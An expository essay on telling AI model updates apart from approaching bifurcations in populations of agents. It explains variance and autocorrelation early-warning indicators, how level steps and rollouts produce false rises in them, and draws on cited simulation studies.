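# Telling Model Updates Apart from an Approaching Bifurcation in Populations of AI Agents

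## Variance, autocorrelation and the loss of stability they are meant to reveal

Lakes, ocean currents and financial markets can stay in one steady state for a long time and then shift quickly to another. Large populations of AI agents, which are programs that act on their users' behalf and usually run on a language model, may do the same. Some of these shifts happen because a slowly changing condition has eroded the stability of the old state. Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs of this erosion in recorded data, most often using two statistics. The variance measures how widely a series scatters around its average, and the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) is the correlation between each value of the series and the next. A rise in both is the usual warning sign, and *Human Values Matter* (2026) already uses AC1 this way in a simulated community of agents.

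In a hypothetical marketplace, several thousand purchasing agents shop for their users, most of them running on one provider's model. Every hour an analyst records the share of agents that choose a certain product and computes both indicators over the preceding seven days. Over three weeks the share stays near 30%, but its AC1 climbs from 0.50 to 0.75 and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On the tenth day, the provider replaced the model with a newer version. Real updates of this kind do move such shares. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a mock online store, replacing the preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its official release shifted a substantial part of the market among products.

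### A stable state and how it disappears

A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small push, or disturbance. In the marketplace a disturbance might be a stock-out that sends agents to other products for an hour. The simplest equation that has a stable state and can lose it is

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system, t is time and a is a parameter set by outside conditions. When a is positive, the right-hand side is zero at x = √a and x = −√a. If x is slightly above √a, x² exceeds a and x falls back; if it is slightly below, x rises again, so √a is a stable state. Near −√a, x moves away instead, and once it is below −√a it falls without limit.

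If x = √a + u, where u is the disturbance, the equation becomes du/dt = −2√a·u − u². While u is small, the squared term has little effect and u decays approximately as e^(−λt), with λ = 2√a. This λ is the recovery rate, which measures how fast x returns to √a. Here "resilience" means only the recovery rate, though the word has other meanings in ecology and engineering.

As a falls, the system recovers more slowly. At a = 4 the stable state is 2 and the recovery rate is 4. At a = 1 they are 1 and 2. At a = 0.01 they are 0.1 and 0.2, so a disturbance takes twenty times as long to fade as it did at a = 4. The stable and unstable states meet at a = 0, and for negative a there is no resting point, so x falls from wherever it starts. A parameter value at which a stable state disappears or loses its stability is a bifurcation, and this kind is called a fold or saddle-node. The fall in λ as a approaches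 the bifurcation is critical slowing down. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, explain it with a ball in a valley. As the bifurcation nears, the valley floor flattens, so the same push sends the ball further and it takes longer to roll back.

This simple equation is useful because very different systems reduce to it near a fold, once their units are rescaled. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, fit a version of it with added noise to sea-surface temperatures that stand in for the strength of a large Atlantic current system. (They write λ for −a and α for the recovery rate.) They also show that a noisy system can tip before a reaches zero, because a run of random pushes can carry it past the unstable state. For noise of strength σ, the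 mean waiting time is roughly (π/√a)·exp(8a^(3/2)/(3σ²)). At their fitted noise, σ² = 0.3, this is about 340,000 years at a = 1.2 and about 47 years at a = 0.4. The risk of tipping therefore stays low until late in the approach and then rises quickly, which is a large part of why people want a warning.

### What slowing does to a noisy series

A recorded series rarely shows one push dying away undisturbed, because new ones keep arriving. The standard model of a system that random pushes jostle around its stable state is du = −λu dt + σ dW, where dW stands for white noise: pushes that are each independent of the last. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, give its two properties, with Δt for the time between observations:

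variance = σ²/(2λ)  and  AC1 = e^(−λΔt)

Noise adds σ² to the variance per unit of time, and recovery removes 2λ times the current variance. The variance settles where these two rates are equal, at σ²/(2λ).

For data that come in steps, such as hourly shares, the model is u(t+1) = φ·u(t) + ε(t). The coefficient φ = e^(−λΔt) is the fraction of a disturbance that is left after one step, and ε is the fresh noise of that step. Then

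variance = noise variance/(1 − φ²)  and  AC1 = φ

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the same variance by linearising a step-by-step model around its resting point. As λ falls to zero, φ rises to 1 and the variance grows without bound.

Suppose the hourly noise in the marketplace has a variance of 3 (in squared percentage points). With φ = 0.50, the resulting variance is 3/0.75 = 4, a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With φ = 0.75, it is 3/0.4375 = 6.86, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The noise is the same in both cases, so the variance is 1.71 times as large only because the population recovers more slowly. The table extends this calculation. Its last column uses λ = 2√a, which makes the remaining distance to the bifurcation proportional to λ².

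| AC1 (φ) | Recovery rate λ, per hour | Hours until a disturbance halves | Variance, relative to φ = 0.50 | Distance a to the bifurcation, relative to φ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 1.4 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 2.4 | 1.71 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 6.6 | 3.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 13.5 | 7.69 | 0.005 |

The variance barely changes while the system covers the first half of the distance to the bifurcation. If the fold equation describes the system at all, the system has covered about 83% of that distance by the time AC1 has risen from 0.50 to 0.75.

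The figure of 1.71 comes from the step-by-step model, with the noise variance per hour held fixed. In the continuous model with constant σ, variance is proportional to 1/λ, and the same change in AC1 raises it by a factor of 0.693/0.288 = 2.41. The factor is larger because recovery in continuous time removes part of each hour's noise before the hour ends. Slower recovery removes less of it, so the noise variance per hour rises even though σ does not. Anyone checking whether variance has risen as much as AC1 implies has to choose between these models first. The step-by-step model is the natural choice where agents act in hourly rounds.

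The choice of which quantity to record also matters. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyzes a system of two variables with friction between them. Near the bifurcation, the AC1 of one variable approaches 1, while the AC1 of the other settles at a value below 1 that depends only on the friction and the sampling interval. A record of the second variable alone would therefore give no AC1 warning.

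### The usual procedure

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. The analyst first removes the trend, typically by subtracting a smoothed curve from the data, because a drifting average can look like slow, wide fluctuation. The analyst then slides a window along the series and computes the variance and AC1 of the data inside it at each position, which yields a new series for each indicator. The marketplace analyst uses a window of 168 hourly values. In Dakos and Lahti's widely used software toolbox, *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions in Time Series*, the default window is half the record, and the trend is left in by default.

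The last step is to check whether the indicator is rising, usually with Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of values in the indicator series in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the variances 1.2, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.9 form six pairs, five rising and one falling, so τ = 4/6 = 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a series that only falls to 1 for a series that only rises.

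Dakos and colleagues tested these indicators on a simulated stock of grazed vegetation. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970. With windows of half the record, AC1 rose with τ = 0.94 after detrending. To see how often chance alone gives such a trend, they generated 1,000 artificial series from a stationary model (one whose properties do not change over time) fitted to the same data. Chance almost never produced the trend in AC1, but the probability for the standard deviation was 0.073, which is a weak result given that they had deliberately driven the system to collapse.

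Kendall's τ can be high even when no transition is approaching. In *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022) simulated 400 series from a similar model with the grazing rate held constant, and τ ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. This happens because neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the indicator drifts smoothly over long stretches. The spread widens with the window: a τ at the 90th percentile for windows of 5% of the record is only at the 60th for windows of half the record. Chen and colleagues also warn that a p-value of 0.1% from a comparison with artificial series means that a stationary linear process would rarely produce the trend, not that a transition is 99.9% likely. A model update halfway through the record also makes a population non-stationary, so it could produce a low p-value too.

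Windows can also contain too little data. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* reports an experiment in which researchers warmed populations every fifteen days and sampled them every three. Thirty-day windows on the first half of the record contained only ten observations each, and the indicators often fell over time, although in theory they should rise.

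### Two assumptions

A rise in variance or AC1 can be read as lost resilience only if the parameter changes so slowly that, within any one window, the system behaves as if the parameter were constant. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen state this condition explicitly, since variance and AC1 are properties of a system in equilibrium. Dakos and colleagues add that the indicators can signal a transition only if conditions move the system gradually towards the bifurcation, and that they do not apply where outside conditions change faster than the system responds. A provider that swaps one model for another overnight changes conditions that quickly.

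Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) are reliable signs of lost stability only if the noise stays the same. Stronger noise raises the variance but not AC1, which is why analysts like to see both rise together. That safeguard fails when the disturbances start to last longer or shorter than before. Morr and Boers study red noise, in which disturbances fade at a rate θ. The variance is then proportional to 1/(λθ(λ + θ)), where λ is the population's recovery rate, and exchanging λ and θ leaves both the variance and AC1 unchanged. A population that recovers more slowly can therefore give the same two values as one whose disturbances last longer, say because sellers have started to run promotions for days instead of hours. If λ falls while the disturbances get shorter, the changes can cancel and the indicators give no warning.

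### Slowing without collapse

Even if both assumptions hold and the recovery rate has fallen, collapse does not necessarily follow. Kéfi and colleagues varied the vegetation's carrying capacity in the grazing model. At a capacity of 10, the vegetation collapses at a fold bifurcation. At 5.2 it declines sharply but continuously, and at 2 it declines smoothly with no bifurcation. In all three cases recovery slowed and variance and autocorrelation rose, though they rose less steeply in the smooth case. They also rose before bifurcations at which a population declines gradually to zero or a steady level gives way to small cycles.

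A system can also shift abruptly without slowing beforehand. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects such cases, including shifts that follow one large outside shock. In one model of a hunted population, the variance falls before the collapse. A sound signal supports the more modest claim that the system has become more sensitive to disturbances.

In the marketplace, it is still unclear whether a parameter has been drifting and will keep drifting, or changed once. If the parameter a has been falling steadily towards a fold, the rise in AC1 implies that it covered 83% of the distance in 21 days. At that pace it would cover the rest in a little over four days, counted from the middle of the last seven-day window, which puts the bifurcation within about a day of the alarm. The estimate is rough (an AC1 of 0.75 from 168 values has a standard error of about 0.05,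 which moves the date by several days), but it would justify halting trades tonight. If the parameter instead made a single lasting change on the day of the update, the same AC1 means that disturbances now take 2.4 hours to halve instead of one, and will still take 2.4 hours next week. The update may not have changed the recovery rate at all, since a shift in the average share can raise both variance and AC1 by itself.

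## What a model update changes in a population of agents

The distinction between the state x and the parameter a in the fold equation, dx/dt = a − x², also applies to agents. The state of the marketplace includes the share of agents that choose the product, their remaining budgets and the contents of their memories. Its parameters are the things that determine how agents respond to that state, such as the marketplace's rules, the users' instructions and the model. When a provider replaces the model, the agents see the same prices and memories but respond to them differently.

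Unlike a grazing rate, which can rise gradually, a model has no intermediate stages between versions, so replacing it changes the population's parameters in a single lasting jump, called a parameter step. The jump can move the average state (a level step), change the size of the random disturbances (a noise step) or change the recovery rate (a recovery step), and one update can do all three. The Gemini replacement that moved market shares in Allouah and colleagues' mock store amounted to a level step. A recovery step is harder to observe, and the most direct evidence that changing the agents can produce one comes from a simulation.

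### A simulated community with altered values

CIVA, the simulated community in *Human Values Matter*, normally starts with 25 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They work in three factories that together produce at most 25 units a day, and each agent needs about one unit a day to survive. Agents can also share resources, attack one another or raise new members. The researchers altered the agents' values with a short paragraph in the prompt. To remove benevolence, for example, they told an agent to act "with indifference toward others' needs".

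To find the tipping point, they ran communities that started with anywhere from 3 to 33 agents, gave each agent a 50% chance of receiving the altered prompt, and estimated the average daily change in population at each size. That change is zero at two sizes. The larger is the stable state, and the smaller is the tipping point, an unstable state below which the community tends to die out. The gap between them is the number of agents that a community at its stable size can lose before it collapses.

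The table gives this gap and the AC1 of the population size, both from *Human Values Matter*. The recovery rates follow from λ = −ln(AC1), with one day between observations.

| Value removed | Gap, in agents | Gap, relative to none removed | AC1 | Recovery rate λ, per day | λ, relative to none removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.46 |
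| Power | 11.2 | 0.59 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.73 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 1.13 | 0.958 | 0.043 | 2.84 |

In the fold equation, the gap between the stable and unstable states and the recovery rate λ both equal 2√a. If the altered prompts changed only a, the two relative columns would match. They agree in direction for all three values but not in size. For example, removing tradition widened the gap by 13% but nearly tripled the recovery rate.

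The AC1 values are probably the weaker half of the comparison. An AC1 of 0.985 means that a disturbance takes 46 days to halve, but the runs lasted only 50 or 100 days, so a community still growing towards its stable size would look like one recovering slowly. The step-by-step model also fits badly. With tradition removed, it predicts a correlation of about 0.68 between values nine days apart, but the measured correlation turns negative at eight to ten days. The ordering of the four conditions is more reliable than the recovery rates, and it means that changing the agents alone, with the same factories and rules, can move a population towards or away from its tipping point.

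Prompting is a cruder way to change a model's values than updating it. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's benevolence fell from 5.48 to 1.21 when the prompt told it to reject benevolence, and an ordinary update is unlikely to move a model that far in one direction. *Human Values Matter* also notes that prompting produces temporary and probabilistic shifts, leaves the model itself unchanged, and cannot guarantee that only the intended value moves. Updates cannot guarantee this either, since retraining changes many dispositions together. The simulated world was also deliberately harsh, which makes cooperation more important than it would be where resources are plentiful. Each community kept the same mixture of values throughout, so none had to adapt to a change partway through.

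The researchers repeated the main experiments with a Mistral model instead of GPT-4o. The broad pattern held, but they caution that the thresholds for collapse depend on the model. For someone monitoring a real population, this caution matters as much as the results for individual values.

### Same rules, different models

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models in *Indirect tipping*, using a game about conventions. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a word from a short list. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last three meetings. Once the whole population uses one word, the researchers add committed agents that always use another and look for the smallest committed share that overturns the convention.

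In the large populations, each model is reduced to a table that gives the probability of every word for every possible memory, so a model update in this game changes only the table. The effect can be drastic. When the two words are "trust" and "anticipation", a DeepSeek population that has agreed on "trust" drifts to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size can move a population from "anticipation" to "trust". In a Llama population, even the smallest committed group breaks either convention, and the agents never settle on the other word.

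Flint and colleagues infer that a platform could acquire new weaknesses when its agents adopt newly released models, and they name Chirper and Moltbook, two social networks for AI agents, as examples. They did not test this, because each of their populations ran on one model throughout.

Two versions of a model from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) kept the protocol fixed and varied only the model. Ten agents with one-sentence personas discussed subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds and answered the same six survey questions after each round. The answers placed each agent on a scale from −1 to 1, with an initial standard deviation across agents of 0.47. By the end, this had fallen to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only to 0.36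 with its successor, Claude Sonnet 5. With the OpenAI models, the newer one ended with less spread, 0.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol compared with 0.34 for the much earlier GPT-4.1. On a second issue, the four-day week, the spread was again smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.12) than with Claude Sonnet 5 (0.25), but the difference between them was smaller.

In another experiment, five agents started firmly for the subsidies and five firmly against. The two camps stayed apart with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash (final spreads of 0.75 and 0.71) but largely merged with Claude Opus 5 (0.18). In a control without discussion, every agent stayed on its own side in all five models tested, so agents changed sides because of the discussion. Each result is based on three to five runs of ten agents.

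This spread across agents at one moment is a different quantity from the variance of a series over time, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did not measure recovery from disturbances. A link between spread and recovery is still plausible. If agents simply average one another's views, a disturbance that shifts the average leaves it shifted, whereas agents that hold on to their own positions pull it back. An update that makes agents more willing to follow their peers could therefore slow the population's recovery even if each agent, tested alone, behaves as before.

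### How a new version reaches the agents

All these studies give every agent the same model from the start. In practice, a new version reaches a population by one of several routes, and the route determines what the analyst sees.

A provider-wide change moves all agents built on one provider's model to a new version at about the same time. 财经网's *GPT5.5将于10月14日下线* (2026), a notice on a Chinese business news site, reports OpenAI's September announcement that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on October 14, 2026, on every subscription plan. Even so, some agents would move before that date, and not all to the same model, because OpenAI urged Codex users to switch soon and offered them two replacements, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

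In a staggered rollout the provider moves one group after another. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 but stay available in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers on the Enterprise plan kept the GPT-5 models for six days longer than most other users. Let s be the share of agents on the new version. If the agents do not influence one another, the population's average state is

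(1 − s) · old average + s · new average

Suppose an update raises the share of agents that choose the product from 30% to 34%, and the provider moves a tenth of the agents to the new version each day. The population's average then rises by 0.4 percentage points a day for ten days. The gradual rollout turns a step in the parameter into a ramp, which on a chart resembles a slow drift toward a bifurcation.

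When agents influence one another, the population's response need not be proportional to s. *Human Values Matter* varied the share of agents with an altered value in steps of 25 points. The community's long-run size changed abruptly at around 25% when the prompt removed benevolence, and at around 75% when it encouraged the pursuit of power. These thresholds are rough because there were only three runs at each share. If a real population has such a threshold, a staggered rollout moves the population toward it gradually, with s as the slowly changing parameter. The population is then really approaching a bifurcation, and rising indicators would be a correct warning.

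Voluntary migration leaves the timing to users. Quartz (2026) reported that when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT, paying subscribers could keep GPT-5.3 for three more months. OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users* describes a similar arrangement for organizations, whose accounts move to the newest models automatically unless an administrator turns on temporary access to older ones. Agents that stay on an older version in this way run on a pinned version. Users who migrate early may differ from those who stay. If they migrate because their agents have been performing badly, s rises fastest when the population is in trouble.

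### Changes that nobody announced

A provider can also alter a model without renaming it, sometimes with a public notice, as when OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to give more readable answers with fewer long lists. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model's Canvas editing panel in the same round of changes. An analyst who logs only model names would miss both.

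*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) collects cases with no such notice. The best-known early evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The paper also cites an Anthropic report on errors in its own systems in 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place. A fault like that changes the behavior of part of the population temporarily, so it does not produce a lasting step. In tests by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and acknowledge that ordinary randomness can look the same.

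Even a much larger difference can have an unclear cause. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studies an agent that chooses among eleven ways of answering, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence, and GPT-4o judges the answers. The agent becomes more likely to reuse a strategy after a win and less likely after a loss. Liu trained the agent on text tasks, moved it to visual tasks, and measured how much the earlier training affected the strategies it ended up with. This "coupling" is zero if the earlier training has no effect, and Liu calls values above 0.5 strong.

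Eight runs in May 2026 gave an average coupling of 1.18. Eight runs in June with the same protocol and the same dated version of GPT-4o all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But on June 27 Liu reached the same named version through a different reseller, and the coupling was strong again, at 1.25 in five runs and 1.01 in five more with a slightly different learning rule.

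If OpenAI had changed the model for good, both routes should have led to the changed model. A fault at the first reseller fits the three results at least as well. The reseller may have served another model under the same label, or returned no usable judgments. The exact zeros favor the second possibility, because the agent picks its strategies at random and two training runs would almost never end with identical preferences unless the preferences had not moved at all. In a separate accuracy test, Liu discards a set of all-zero GPT-4o results as a data artifact. The difference between May and June (p < 0.0001) establishes only that the batches differ. Liu also describes the second route in one place as a replication through the official API, but states in another that nobody attempted one.

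The marketplace analyst could make a similar mistake if AC1 jumps without an update notice, by marking a "silent update" on the chart at the date of the jump. Because that date comes from the series itself, it is not evidence that an update caused the jump. The analyst could get independent evidence by sending a fixed set of prompts every day by the same route the agents use.

### When a step is exogenous

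A step is exogenous if its timing does not depend on the state of the population. Scheduled retirements are usually exogenous. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5.6's removal from ChatGPT for December 23, 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI's general rule of retiring models "two generations back" to free up computing power. No single marketplace influences that date. If AC1 in a marketplace rises soon after it, the rise did not cause the update.

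A change in a population's behavior after a model update may still have another cause. If shopping agents change models on December 23, for example, demand would shift anyway because Christmas is two days away. When the timing of an update is set independently of the agents' behavior, that behavior can't have caused the update, but the update may still coincide with another cause of the change.

An update is not exogenous if someone made it because of what the agents were doing. The clearest case is an operator who returns to the old version after the agents misbehave. In a related case, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying users objected to losing it. Whether that reversal was exogenous depends on the population under study. Its timing depended on the behavior of ChatGPT's users as a whole, but it was exogenous for a small marketplace whose agents happened to run on ChatGPT,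 since the marketplace had no part in the decision.

Reactive timing can make a rollback look effective when it did nothing. Suppose the marketplace is stable with a true AC1 of 0.50. An estimate from 168 hourly values has a standard error of about 0.067, so it exceeds 0.60 by chance in roughly one week out of fifteen. If the operator restores the old version whenever this happens, the next week's estimate will be 0.50 on average, and the rollback will seem to have lowered AC1 by more than 0.10. A rollback is informative as an experiment only if its timing does not depend on the indicator it is supposed to improve.

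### What continues after the step

A population of agents can take weeks to adjust to a model that changed overnight. Agents' memories still contain records from the old version. For instance, OpenAI lets users continue old GPT-4.5 conversations with GPT-5.5, so the new model works from a history it did not write. Operators rewrite prompts that no longer work, and users change their requests as they learn what to expect from the new version. Each adjustment alters how the agents respond, so the population's parameters keep changing after the update is complete.

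A simple description of this is a step followed by a decaying adjustment:

λ(t) = λ_end + (λ_start − λ_end) · e^(−t/τ)

Here λ_start is the recovery rate just after the update, λ_end is the value at which it settles, and τ is the adjustment time. Suppose the marketplace update immediately lowers λ from 0.693 to 0.511 per hour, which raises AC1 from 0.50 to 0.60, and λ then drifts towards 0.288 with τ = 5 days. AC1 reaches 0.69 after five days and 0.73 after eleven, on its way to 0.75. A single change by the provider therefore raises AC1 for almost two weeks. This rise slows with time, whereas λ = 2√a falls faster and faster if a moves steadily towards a fold. But λ may not settle at a safe value. If users respond to worse results by giving their agents instructions that make the results worse still, the update has started a gradual approach to a bifurcation.

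An update can leave the population less resilient even without any adjustment. If a rise in the indicators came from a single step, the rise is no reason to expect a collapse on a particular date, because nothing is carrying the parameter further. The recovery rate still stays lower after the step. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's Atlantic model, a single step from a = 1.2 to a = 0.4, with no drift before or after, would cut the expected wait for a random tipping from hundreds of thousands of years to a few decades. The CIVA community shows a similar loss of resilience. If an outage removed ten agents at once, the unaltered community would tend to recover, while the community without benevolence, which can lose only about five, would tend to die out.

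## How an update produces a false rise in both indicators

After an update, the moving window contains data from two versions of the model until it has moved completely past the update. The usual procedure treats the data as one series, so both indicators can rise even if the population recovers from disturbances as quickly as before. This rise can be as large as one caused by real slowing.

### A shift in the average

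Suppose that an update moves the average state by δ and changes nothing else, so the series still fluctuates around its average with variance s² and autocorrelation φ. A fraction p of the data in the window comes after the update. The mean of the whole window then lies pδ above the old average and (1−p)δ below the new one. Every value before the update sits an extra pδ below the window's mean, and every value after it sits an extra (1−p)δ above. The squares of these extra deviations average (1−p)·p²δ² + p·(1−p)²δ² over the window, which simplifies to p(1−p)δ². Hence

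variance = s² + p(1−p)δ²

AC1 is the covariance between successive values divided by the variance. Two successive values almost always fall on the same side of the update and share the same extra deviation, so the covariance grows by the same amount:

AC1 = (φs² + p(1−p)δ²)/(s² + p(1−p)δ²)

These formulas leave out the one pair of values that straddles the update. In the example below, with a window of 168 values, including that pair lowers AC1 by only about 0.01.

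Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove a general version for series with any number of breaks. The added term is the variance of the segments' averages, each weighted by its share of the data. A moving window that contains a break has the same bias. The term is always positive, so an update that lowers the average raises the indicators as much as one that causes an equal rise. The larger the shift, the closer AC1 comes to 1, whatever φ is, which Casini and colleagues trace to a result Perron published in 1990.

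In the marketplace, the share of agents that choose the product had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and an AC1 of 0.50. If the update lifts the average share from 30% to 34%, δ is 4 points, or twice the standard deviation. When the update lies in the middle of the window, it adds p(1−p)δ² = 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the variance, which doubles from 4 to 8. AC1 goes from 0.50 to (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Both indicators rise even though the agents still halve a disturbance in one hour.

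### Why the size of the rise settles little

If the population's recovery had really slowed until AC1 was 0.75, the variance would have risen by a factor of 1.71 instead of 2.00. In general, a level step that raises AC1 from φ to φ′ multiplies the variance by (1−φ)/(1−φ′), while real slowing in the step-by-step model multiplies it by (1−φ²)/(1−φ′²). The increase from the level step is larger by a factor of (1+φ′)/(1+φ). This factor can't exceed 1.33 when φ is 0.50, and the limit is lower when φ starts higher. The table gives the peak values for steps of several sizes, starting from φ = 0.50.

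| Size of the level step, in standard deviations | AC1 at the peak | Variance at the peak, relative to before | Variance if real slowing had produced the same AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.25 | 2.64 |

One week of hourly data is too little to detect such differences. With 168 values, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 14% when φ is 0.50 and about 21% when φ is 0.75, so the ratio of two such estimates is uncertain by roughly 25%. Telling a ratio of 2.00 from one of 1.71 with any confidence would take windows of about ten weeks, and by then the provider may well have released another version.

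A level step gives 2.00, which lies between the values that the step-by-step model (1.71) and the continuous model (2.41) predict for real slowing. More data would therefore not help an analyst who is unsure which model applies.

The common safeguard, requiring both indicators to rise, can rule out very short shocks but not level steps. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025), a guide to detecting such signals in sound recordings of ecosystems, recommends it because a single shock tends to raise variance more than autocorrelation. If the marketplace share jumps by 20 points for one hour, for example, the variance of the window rises from 4 to about 6.4 and AC1 falls to 0.31. A level step raises both indicators because it adds the same amount to the variance and to the covariance.

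The main difference between a level step and a real rise in φ appears at longer lags. Casini and colleagues show that the step adds the same term to the covariance at every lag, so the autocorrelation levels off at a positive value instead of fading to zero. In the marketplace example, values ten hours apart have a correlation of 0.50 in the window with the level step, but the correlation would be 0.06 if the population's φ had really risen to 0.75. The usual procedure does not show this difference because it computes only the lag-1 autocorrelation.

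### The hump

As the window slides past the update, the share p of its data that comes after the update grows from 0 to 1. The added term p(1−p)δ² rises from zero, peaks at p = 0.5 and returns to zero, so both indicators rise and fall over exactly one window length. AC1 climbs steeply at first. With δ = 2s and φ = 0.50, it reaches 0.63 when a tenth of the window lies after the update, which is 17 hours in a seven-day window. An analyst who plots each value at the middle of its window will see the rise begin half a window before the update, so it will look like an advance warning.

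The hump is easy to recognize once it is complete, but an alarm usually goes off before then. Suppose the window is half the record, the default in the toolbox by Dakos and Lahti, and the update comes three quarters of the way through the record. The last window covers the second half of the record, with the update in its middle. The indicators stay level until the update, then rise until the record ends at the top of the hump. Sampling noise aside, Kendall's τ is 0.75, because the later value is higher in three quarters of all pairs of indicator values and equal in the rest. An update anywhere in the last quarter of the record also produces a rise with no fall.

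Half-length windows are common in published work. Banerjee, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Chemical contamination mediated regime shifts in planktonic systems*, used them on a simulated lake in which random fluctuations pushed the plankton into another state. Over the 760 days before the shift, AC1 and standard deviation both fell. When they analyzed only the last 260 days, the indicators performed much better. With half-length windows, the analyst's choice of start date also sets the window length, so in a record with an update it determines how much of the hump is visible.

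Trying several window lengths, which *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* also advises, does not expose a level step. The hump in variance has height δ²/4 for every window length, and only its width changes. Five days after the marketplace update, windows of 7, 10 and 14 days would give AC1 values of 0.72, 0.75 and 0.74. An analyst could easily take this agreement as confirmation that a bifurcation is approaching.

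The hump from a single shift in the average is too short to explain the AC1 in the marketplace. The provider replaced the model on the tenth day, so a seven-day window has moved past the change by the seventeenth. The shift could explain a high AC1 in the second week, but not one that is still 0.75 on the twenty-first day. A ten-day rollout would last long enough, but its effect is too small. If the share rises by 0.4 points a day, a seven-day window spans 2.8 points of the rise, which adds 2.8²/12 = 0.65 to the variance and lifts AC1 only to 0.57. Some other parameter must have changed, at the update or since.

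A temporary fault produces a different pattern. Suppose misrouted requests move the share by 6 points for 24 hours, and it then returns to normal. During that day, the variance rises from 4 to about 8.4 and AC1 rises to about 0.74. Both stay there until the faulty day begins to leave the window, then drop within a day.

Several small updates in one window can be harder to handle than one large update, because large jumps are easy to locate and remove but jumps of about one standard deviation are not. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) points out that a changing mean creates autocorrelation even when the noise is independent, and that the usual methods perform poorly when the mean shifts often. If a provider releases versions at shorter and shorter intervals, the combined effect of many small jumps can grow in a way that looks like a trend.

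### Smooth trends and the evidence on false positives

A gradual change in the average can also make both indicators rise falsely. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, tested this with twelve simple curves of growth and decay, including linear, quadratic, exponential and logistic ones. None of these curves can have a critical transition, so any warning is false. They added noise that was either constant in size or proportional to the value, and computed the indicators in windows of 500 steps along series of 10,000. Standard deviation and AC1 rose together in 11 of the 24 combinations of curve and noise in their tables (their text gives the total as 22).

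A curve affects the indicators in the same way as a level step, except that the slope replaces the jump. If the curve rises by an amount R within a window, it adds about R²/12 to both the variance and the covariance. Quadratic growth from 0 to 1 is almost flat in the first window but rises by about 0.1 in the last, which adds about 0.0008 to a noise variance of 0.0001. AC1 therefore climbs from near zero to about 0.89 and the standard deviation triples, although the noise is independent from one step to the next and its variance never changes. With linear growth, AC1 stays at about 0.68, which is high but does not rise, so there is no warning. When the noise variance was constant, the false warnings appeared for the curves that get steeper over most or all of the record.

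Jäger and Füllsack then tested ways to remove the false positives. Subtracting each window's mean or rescaling the whole series could not remove any, because neither operation changes how the data vary within a window relative to other windows. Detrending removed all of them, whether Jäger and Füllsack subtracted a straight line fitted to each window, a polynomial fitted to the whole series or a moving average of the previous 50 values. In the record of global surface temperature, both indicators also rose in the raw data but not after detrending. They conclude that analysts must always detrend.

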